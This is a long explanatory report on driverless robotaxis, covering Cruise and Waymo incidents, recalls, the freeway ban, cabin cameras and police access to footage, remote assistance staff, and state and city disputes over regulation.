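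The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November, and its chief executive resigned. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete reports and $112,500 to the CPUC. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

Cruise could fix the software fault more easily than it could regain officials' trust, because they could not judge whether a repair was adequate if they could not rely on the company's account of what had gone wrong. Every regulator depends on companies for much of its evidence, so candour matters for later systems too, even though the dragging does not show that a Waymo would also pull over after hitting someone.

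### Blocked fire crews and the December 2025 power cut

San Francisco's fire department complained about driverless cars well before the Cruise crash. The cars stopped in front of emergency vehicles, drove into fire scenes and nearly ran over hoses. In January 2023 firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to keep it away from their hoses. That August the department said two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise released video and argued that the ambulance had room to pass. The disputed case does not establish that the cars caused a death, but the department had 74 reports of interference, so the problem was not limited to one call.

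Waymo had a much larger breakdown on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the SFCTA's count must include cars that stopped more than once. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

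People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. That was between four and five crossings for every long stop.

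Waymo's confirmation rule began as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it stopped working when hundreds of cars needed help at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it could now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars would not need to request help at each dark traffic light. Its representatives would not say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had per car, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. That makes it hard for the city to judge the improvement. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also damage roads and phone networks.

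### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped correctly but then drove on too soon. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August software release had changed how its cars predicted other vehicles' movements. The cars are programmed not to obstruct buses, and after the release some began to treat a stopped school bus as one they were blocking, so they moved out of its way.

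Waymo traced the fault, which a single software release had spread across its fleet, to a first known case on September 22. Between November 5 and 17, it updated all 3,067 affected cars with a release that was supposed to remove the fault. The company knew of 12 citations but no collisions.

But the violations continued, and by mid-January Austin's school district had counted 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). One on January 12 had a different cause. A Waymo stopped for a school bus, and its system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

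In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported school-bus incidents had happened after the company said its fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

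Human drivers break the same rule an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026). Austin's district reported thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by people, according to School Bus Fleet. But Waymo had very few cars in the city. Even if people committed 9,000 violations, Waymo's 24 would equal about 0.27% of that number. A fleet of 300 cars, each driving about 130 miles a day, would do about 0.15% of the driving in a city of a million people who drive the national average. This rough comparison suggests that Waymo's cars may have been worse than people at following this rule, even though they crash less often overall.

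### KitKat and the child in Santa Monica

On October 27, 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Surveillance video published that December showed that the cat was already under the car while it was stopped, and that a woman was crouching nearby to coax the cat out. A human driver might not have seen the cat, but would probably have noticed the woman and waited.

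Human drivers kill many cats, so KitKat's death alone can't show whether Waymos kill more of them. But it raises the question of how well the cars can detect something underneath them, including a small child. A city supervisor responded by calling for local voters to have a say over driverless cars. Pet deaths also prompted Waymo to explain more about how its software works, according to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025).

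Three months later, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car waiting in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It estimated that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA is asking more broadly whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles nearby.

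Waymo's own figures, a slowdown from 17 mph to 6 mph, show why the approach speed matters. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, here 17² − 6² = 253, or about 15.9². The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph, the speed limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The limit at the site itself was 25 mph. Waymo's comparison may be right about how quickly its car reacted, but it does not establish whether the car was going too fast for the conditions.

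Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, which was much better than Cruise's conduct with regulators in 2023. But the wider public first heard about it from Waymo's blog post five days later, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### The freeway ban and two recalls

On the night of November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a part of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on another freeway. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted similar incidents in May, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

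Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California. The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had found eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. At the end of November, the company still had no permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways instead.

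The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

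The absence of injuries is weak evidence that the freeway incidents were harmless, because construction crews work on foot behind lane closures and rely on drivers to stay out. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared fault rather than an isolated error. Waymo's published safety comparison leaves out freeways, so the DMV had no average to compare the incidents with. The incidents are much weaker evidence about Waymo's driving on city streets, where the ban does not apply.

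### Cases in China

China has had similar failures, but outsiders know less about their causes. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance switched on approached roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province. The system warned the driver, who took over, but the car hit a barrier seconds later and three students died. As in the Florida crash, the system depended on a person to deal with an emergency it could not handle.

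Xiaomi published details from the car's log within days of the crash. The government told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving, and in September Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars for a software update. The crash is evidence about warnings and human takeovers, but it does not show how a driverless car would handle the same roadworks.

In August 2025 one of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger, who was unhurt. The accident suggests that driverless systems can also fail at roadworks, though there is too little public evidence to compare its cause with that of Waymo's freeway failures. The mass breakdown in Wuhan in 2026 was more like what happened during San Francisco's power cut. Chinese authorities stopped granting robotaxi permits for several months after the Wuhan breakdown, whereas Waymo's service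 in San Francisco resumed quickly.

### How much weight a single failure should have

The average number of stalled cars can hide this danger. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has an independent 1% chance of stalling on any given evening. About ten will stall each evening, and crews can probably clear them. If all 1,000 stall together one evening in a hundred, the average is still ten an evening, but the city has to deal with 1,000 stalled cars at once, possibly during an emergency. December's power cut was closer to the second pattern.

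Unfamiliar mistakes are also harder for other people to respond to. A firefighter can tell a confused driver to move, but may have to call the company about an empty car. San Francisco officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond.

Supporters such as Slotkin reply that a company can also repair every car quickly. This is an advantage, but the school-bus and freeway incidents show that a quick update may not solve the problem. Regulators need evidence that the failure has stopped, not just confirmation that every car has the new software.

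Supporters are also right that deaths caused by human drivers get less attention. American drivers killed about 17 pedestrians on an average day in 2018, and few people outside the victims' communities know their names. Herzberg's death led to a federal investigation and changes to a whole fleet. The added scrutiny made sense because the findings could prevent the same failure in many other cars. But her death did not show that self-driving cars would always be more dangerous than human drivers.

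Averages are therefore better evidence of whether the cars reduce harm overall, as long as they cover the relevant roads and companies report honestly. Single failures are more useful for deciding what a company must fix and where its cars should stop driving until it does. California's freeway order, for example, lets Waymo keep carrying passengers on city streets, where its injury record is strong, but requires it to show that its cars can handle lane closures before they return to the state's freeways.

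## Cameras, data and remote control

A driverless car has to record the street to drive. With no driver on board, the operator also needs another way to monitor passengers and a connection to staff who can help when the car's software can't determine what to do. Privacy advocates object to the recordings, and some politicians fear someone could misuse the connection.

### What a robotaxi records

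Waymo's latest Jaguars carry 29 cameras, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). They also have radar, laser sensors and outside microphones for detecting sirens. Under Waymo's privacy policy, last updated in August 2026, the company films the inside of the car during every trip. It records sound inside only while a passenger is talking to support staff or has switched on the microphones. It also stores each trip's route and works out which places a passenger visits often.

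Waymo's help page *Cameras inside the car* gives several reasons for filming passengers, such as finding lost items, helping in an emergency and checking that people follow the rules.

The policy sets no fixed limit on how long Waymo keeps video. The company keeps names and trip histories while an account is active, and promises to keep nothing for longer than "reasonably necessary". In at least one case, it deleted cabin video within months. A thief rode a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, stole some men's shorts and left in the same car. The cabin video was gone by the time a police warrant reached Waymo in April 2026, and the outside cameras' footage didn't help because Waymo blurs faces. Early deletion protects passengers, but without a published limit they can't hold Waymo to it.

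Waymo can share trip details with an employer who pays for a ride, or with a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. Its remote staff also check whether cars are clean or occupied, presumably by looking inside. Motional told Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in a letter that its remote staff can see only outside the car. His office published the letter with those of six other companies, in a file that opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

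### Advertising and AI training

Waymo's policy allows it to use personal information to tailor advertising. In California's legal terms, it may "sell" or "share" passengers' identifiers and records of their online activity with advertising partners, including social media platforms. The state's definition of a sale covers exchanges for anything of value, not just money. Cabin video is not among the data listed for this purpose. Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data* explains how passengers can opt out through a setting in the app.

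Most passengers need a Google account to book a Waymo ride. Waymo's policy bars it from giving their data to Google for Google's own purposes without their consent, except in some cases, such as legal requests.

In April 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased draft of Waymo's policy. The draft described training generative AI on cabin video linked to a passenger's identity and included a way to opt out. Waymo said it had "no plans" to use the video for targeted advertising, TechSpot reported. It called the draft "placeholder text", according to HotHardware's *Waymo Sets Course For In-Car Cameras To Train AI*.

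Waymo's August 2026 policy does not mention generative AI. But it lets the company use passengers' information for research and to develop new products, and in the section for Europe, that information includes camera recordings. This wording is broad enough to cover training AI on cabin video, so the denial about advertising does not settle the main question about the draft.

Tesla told Markey that it stores vehicle data in encrypted or de-identified form. It said no one can access the data unless a safety-critical event occurs, the user consents or the law requires access.

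### Supervising passengers

In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds who had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo car. Police said that Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour and that the company then disabled the car and called the police, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. Officers had been told that someone was firing a real gun from a moving vehicle. They released the teenagers to their parents and waited for the cabin video before deciding on charges, FindLaw reported.

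Supervision can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* reports that a woman filmed a Waymo questioning her about her age. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) includes a case in Los Angeles where firefighters opened the door on a man who had fallen asleep on his way home from a party.

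Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, told NPR that some supervision makes sense. He compared the cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror, and said that a company whose car came back with slashed seats would want to check the video. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, disputed that passengers have to be monitored and said companies could build in technology that protects privacy. He also doubted that passengers know how Waymo will use the recordings. Schneier's examples justify watching during a ride and keeping the video until someone has checked the car, but not much longer.

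### Police requests for footage

Police began asking for robotaxi footage before the cars had many passengers. In December 2021, San Francisco detectives investigating the murder of an Uber driver noticed that several Waymos had driven past at about the right time. A sergeant drafted a warrant for hours of their footage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Car Footage Gives Police Controversial New Tool* (2023). The city's police also had a training document that told officers the cars could be useful in investigations, according to IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage*.

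Detectives in Chandler, Arizona, had no useful tips about a collision until a judge approved a warrant for Waymo to check whether any of its cars had been nearby. One had filmed a vehicle matching the suspect's, Phoenix New Times reported. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published a Waymo's video of a hit-and-run and asked the public to help identify the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*.

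Nobody outside the companies knows how often police request data from self-driving car operators. By 2023, police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had served at least nine warrants on Waymo and Cruise, according to Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are Newest Mass Surveillance Tool*. That count covers only two places and predates most of Waymo's growth. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases. The total includes requests for Waymo data, according to NPR, but Google gives no separate figure for them.

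The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search private property or records. To get one, they must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But they don't need a warrant to watch a public street, and a business can generally choose to give them its own security video.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of location records held by a phone company, because such records reveal much about a person's life. A robotaxi passenger's trip history resembles those records more than a short clip of a street does. Legal scholars consider the rules for robotaxi footage unsettled, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*.

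Waymo's policy may be stricter than the law requires. ABC15's *Law enforcement using Waymo video footage to solve cases* reported that the company generally asks police for a valid warrant or court order. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it would challenge, limit or reject requests without a proper legal basis, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. But the company could change this approach, and its privacy policy already lets it disclose data to protect people's safety or property. In San Mateo, Waymo called the police itself.

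### Moving cameras on public streets

Critics are more concerned about people outside the cars, who haven't agreed to be filmed and have no practical way to avoid it. Roughly 1,200 Waymos operate around San Francisco, each driving about 130 miles a day, so the fleet films more than 150,000 miles of driving there daily. One clip reveals little, but footage from many cars could show who attended a protest or visited a clinic.

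Fear of surveillance has already affected how people treat the cars. When people burned several Waymos during the 2025 Los Angeles protests against immigration raids, some apparently believed that police could use the cars' video against them. NPR found no evidence that police did so. Gizmodo reported that police had used robotaxi footage in earlier protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena. A subpoena usually requires less proof than a warrant and often doesn't need a judge's approval.

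Defenders of the cameras reply that the footage helps solve serious crimes, as the Chandler and Los Angeles cases suggest. It can also show who caused a crash. Police already collect video from shops and doorbells, and most passers-by carry a camera phone. But a doorbell camera records one place and its owner decides whether to share the video, while one company controls the footage from an entire robotaxi fleet. A warrant like Chandler's also specifies a place and time instead of a suspect, so police can obtain images of everyone who passed.

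Recordings can settle who was to blame only if outsiders can see them. When Waymo gave a misleading account of how its car killed a cat named KitKat, video from a surveillance camera, rather than from the car, corrected the account.

Blurring faces only partly addresses the privacy objection, because clothing, a car or a home address can still identify someone. Waymo says its systems are not designed to identify individuals, but it acknowledges in its policy for Europe that the data it collects may include faces and number plates. It may therefore blur some images only after recording them.

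British law gives people in the street more control. They can ask Waymo to erase images of them or to provide about 30 seconds of blurred video, but they must give the exact place, date and time, which would be difficult for someone who never noticed the car.

In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority. According to the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 17% would trust robotaxi companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse their personal data, and 39% would not trust them at all. But respondents seemed to worry more about safety. When they could choose up to three main concerns, 48% chose the car's response to unexpected situations, compared with 13% who chose hacking and 7% who chose privacy.

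Americans are more likely to see privacy as a reason to take a robotaxi than as a reason to avoid one. In a YouGov survey of 1,112 adult citizens in May 2026, 26% named more privacy as an advantage over a taxi with a human driver, while 15% named less privacy as a disadvantage. People can enjoy having no stranger in the car and still distrust the company filming them.

### Hacking and connected-car bans

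A hacker might be able to steal recordings, disable a car or make it drive dangerously. Researchers have shown that a hacker can make an ordinary car drive dangerously. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep through its internet connection while a journalist was driving it on a highway. The Jeep's maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Other researchers have misled driver-assistance systems without breaking into a car's computers, for example by putting small stickers on the road to make a Tesla change lanes.

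Stickers meant to trick self-driving cars affect only the cars that pass them. A break-in at a company's central systems is less likely than such a local attack, but it could affect a whole fleet at once and be far worse.

In their letters to Markey, the companies described encrypting their connections and requiring staff to use several forms of identification. Aurora said its driverless trucks do not accept remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder in its remote assistance system could not control them either. This protection is useful, but companies also send new driving software over the air, and an attacker who could alter an update might not need the remote assistance system. The public has few independent tests for judging these defences.

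Governments also worry that a foreign manufacturer could collect data or interfere with cars on orders from its home government. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that bans Chinese and Russian software for driving automation and vehicle communications, starting with 2027 models. The ban extends to communications hardware starting with 2030 models. In practice the rule keeps Chinese robotaxi companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai out of the American market. Waymo, which benefits from having fewer possible competitors, strongly supports the rule. But its use of a vehicle built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr for its newest robotaxi drew criticism in the Senate in February 2026. Waymo says it installs its own driving system in the United States.

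China had already restricted Tesla in 2021, when its military barred the company's cars from some sites because of their cameras. Rules that took effect that October require companies to keep sensitive car data in China unless they pass a security review. This includes video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates. Tesla opened a data centre in Shanghai to comply. China's rules mainly restrict where the data go, while the American rule excludes suppliers. Both governments acted to prevent possible spying or sabotage without having to prove that a company had done either.

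### What remote staff can do

In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the car stays in control throughout. When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a pool of staff. An available worker looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds. The car can reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves most requests itself before anyone answers.

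| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, though US staff can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | Not disclosed |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
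| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph remote-control tool outside training. Tesla lets its staff take over a car remotely only when it is almost stationary, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret. But Waymo had too few remote staff for people to be secretly driving its cars, as some suspect. It had about 70 on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Even working nonstop, they could give each car an average of only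 1.4 minutes an hour, or less than three minutes if half the cars were on the road.

That calculation does not show how much the cars depend on remote workers' help. A worker might spend a few seconds confirming that a seat is empty or approving a path around a fire engine. A raw total would combine both tasks, so regulators would learn more from how often a car acted on driving advice and how often that advice was wrong.

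### The Senate dispute over the Philippines

On February 3, 2026, Markey (2026) asked the seven companies about their remote staff. At a hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told him that some of Waymo's remote staff worked overseas. The answer alarmed members of both parties, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). Waymo later confirmed that about half its remote staff were in the Philippines. It was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. Waymo's team for collisions and other emergencies is based entirely in the United States.

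Markey's report objects that the longer connection could leave staff advising a car based on an out-of-date view of the scene. The extra delay is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels about four feet. That delay could matter if staff were steering, but it is small compared with the seconds a person takes to study the scene and reply. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has set a limit for remote assistance.

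He also objects that the Philippine staff need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that they must have clean driving records, and that it trains them in American road rules and retrains them every six months. The report's main example of bad advice is a remote worker's wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin, and it questions whether that worker had an American licence. The worker was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence about the Philippine staff, but it does weaken the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice.

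Senator Markey warns of a security risk that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). This overstates what Waymo's staff can do, since they cannot steer the cars. But intruders could send false answers to cars' requests for help, and the school bus case shows that a car may act on a false answer. Waymo says it can move the work to another centre if one fails, but this would help only after the company noticed the intrusion.

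On March 31 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was writing a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, delays, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A separate bill would require remote staff for driverless trucks to be in the United States (Hoodline, *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*, 2026). That requirement would keep the jobs in the country and bring the staff under American law, but it would not have prevented the mistake in Michigan. The reporting requirements may therefore do more for safety.

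## Who gets to decide

Federal officials regulate vehicles, states license drivers, and cities manage streets and often license taxis. A driverless car falls under all three, and Congress has never settled whose rules should prevail.

### A vehicle that is also a driver

The federal vehicle safety law of 1966 already preempts, or overrides, some state rules. Once NHTSA has a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state can't set a different one. California can't impose its own brake test, for example. But NHTSA has no standard for how an automated system drives, so states have been free to write their own.

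If a state requires a person behind the wheel of every car, it can accurately call this a rule about drivers, which states have always made. A manufacturer can just as accurately call it a rule about vehicles, because it forces the company to build in a seat, a steering wheel and pedals. A requirement to obey a police officer's hand signals is similarly hard to classify, because it concerns a driver's skill in a person but a software specification in a Waymo.

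States have also taken power from cities. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, and California leaves the decisions to its DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission. Minnesota has no state law on driverless cars, which gives Minneapolis more room to act. In New York City, a company needs permission from both the city and the state even to test with a safety driver.

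### The failed federal bills of 2017 and 2018

In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. The bill would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated cars, but left them in charge of registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from its standards, and the bill would have raised that limit in stages to 100,000. It excluded heavy trucks, as the Teamsters wanted.

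A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October 2017. In March 2018 five Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein and Edward Markey, objected that the bill would displace state safety rules even if NHTSA never wrote any to replace them. They also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. Days later, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In December the bill's sponsors tried and failed to attach it to a spending bill, so it expired with that Congress.

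A few senators can hold up a bill that its sponsors want to pass quickly, so the failure doesn't show that most of Congress opposed a national law. Later attempts also failed. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, and Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced similar legislation again in 2020 and 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### California overrules San Francisco

San Francisco officials had no vote in August 2023 when the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge fares across the city at any hour. Genevieve Shiroma, the only commissioner to vote no, wanted the companies to explain first how they would stop obstructing emergency crews. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted yes because he thought the cars could make the roads safer, but he conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare them with human drivers.

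A week after the CPUC's vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. In October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In December, San Francisco challenged the CPUC's decision in court, but Waymo kept its permission.

A 2024 bill to let California cities write their own rules for self-driving cars failed. Legislators instead gave emergency officials a narrower power, which took effect in July 2026. When an official sends a company an electronic message about an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

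The city's leaders are still looking for help elsewhere. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that traffic jams on July 4 had added to complaints about the previous December's power cut. Maxwell (2026) reported in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that in July Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from nearby San Mateo, introduced a bill to standardise what the companies must do when their cars encounter emergency crews.

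### Vetoes of human-operator bills for trucks

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human driver in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed both. He argued in 2023 that state agencies already had enough power to regulate such vehicles. The first bill had passed the state Senate by 36 votes to 2, more than enough to override a veto in that chamber, but the legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

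Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Both men leave office in January 2027, and Understanding AI warned that their successors might be more receptive to the Teamsters. The dispute is also growing as companies move from testing trucks to using them. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and even lawsuits.

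### Boston and New York

Boston's city council questioned Waymo for four hours on July 24, 2025, after the company had mapped some streets with safety drivers at the wheel. Most of the councillors' objections were about jobs, but Benjamin Weber also complained that Waymo had mapped the city in detail without consulting residents. The next day Erin Murphy announced an ordinance that would require a "human safety operator" in every autonomous vehicle.

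In 2016, Matthew Wansley was the top lawyer at a self-driving start-up that wanted to test in Boston. He told Understanding AI that city and state officials were trying to understand the technology at the time. His company's fleet was too small to attract much opposition. Officials became more hostile as Waymo came closer to offering a service that could replace drivers.

Boston does not seem to have adopted Murphy's rule. Rogelberg wrote in September 2026 that no other American city had proposed or passed a measure like Minneapolis's. That statement overlooks Boston's proposal, but it suggests that the proposal had not become law. Massachusetts legislators also considered requiring a human operator for every self-driving vehicle, and a rival bill would have required one only for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. In 2026 the governor's office dropped a provision to legalise robotaxis after drivers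 protested.

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run driverless pilot programs outside New York City if they could show local support. Bloomberg News' *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reports that she withdrew the plan on February 19 after what her office described as conversations with stakeholders. Route Fifty, citing The New York Times, reported that she wanted unions' support for changes to car insurance, which mattered more to her.

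Waymo's permission to test eight cars in New York City, which required a person in the driver's seat at all times, expired in March. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who joined taxi drivers' 2021 hunger strike, said any company coming to the city would find a government committed to its workers. Waymo has spent an average of about $350,000 a year lobbying city and state officials but does not yet have a driverless service in the city.

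State legislators have proposed different rules. One bill would require a human driver in every car, and another would allow driverless cars that met safety conditions. A third would license driverless cars as taxis, which could let medallion owners sell or lease their medallions to Waymo. App-based drivers, who have no medallions, fear that such a deal would leave them out.

### The Teamsters in the statehouses

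The Teamsters helped defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington State in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that legislation to expand the technology had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, by early May. A proposed pilot in Illinois, which the union also opposed, later failed.

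Most bills in any state legislature fail, so not all of these defeats reflect the union's strength. But opponents can block a bill at any stage, which helps the union when companies want a new law. In states that already allow driverless cars, the union has the harder task of getting a restriction passed and signed. This helps explain why the Teamsters did well in new states in 2026 but could not stop Waymo in California.

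### Washington, Minneapolis and New Jersey

Charles Allen, who chairs the transport committee of the District of Columbia Council, published a much revised version of his robotaxi bill on November 10. It would have allowed 200 cars per operator and 800 in the whole city, and only another law could have raised those limits. It also halved the proposed charge per mile, to 7.5 cents, and cut the application and permit fees for a fleet of 200 cars from $6 million to $165,000. These terms come from *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), published by a group that supports robotaxis.

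Allen also offered drivers bargaining rights and set deadlines for wheelchair-accessible cars, which would have to make up 20% of each fleet by 2034. If officials missed the deadline for deciding on an application, the company would get its permit automatically. Even so, Rogers thought paid rides were unlikely before 2028, because the bill still needed funding in the city's budget and a 30-day review by Congress, and companies would then have to test in the city.

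The committee rejected the bill on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, had called it "irresponsible" to rush legalisation when AI threatened so many jobs (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). Rogers's timetable weakens Lewis George's complaint about speed, but her objection about jobs would apply whenever the service began. A new council takes office in January, so supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

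The Minneapolis city council voted on October 1 to require a human operator in self-driving cars. The operator would have needed a driving licence and immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Mayor Jacob Frey announced his veto the next day (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). He called the ordinance a back-door ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety" (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

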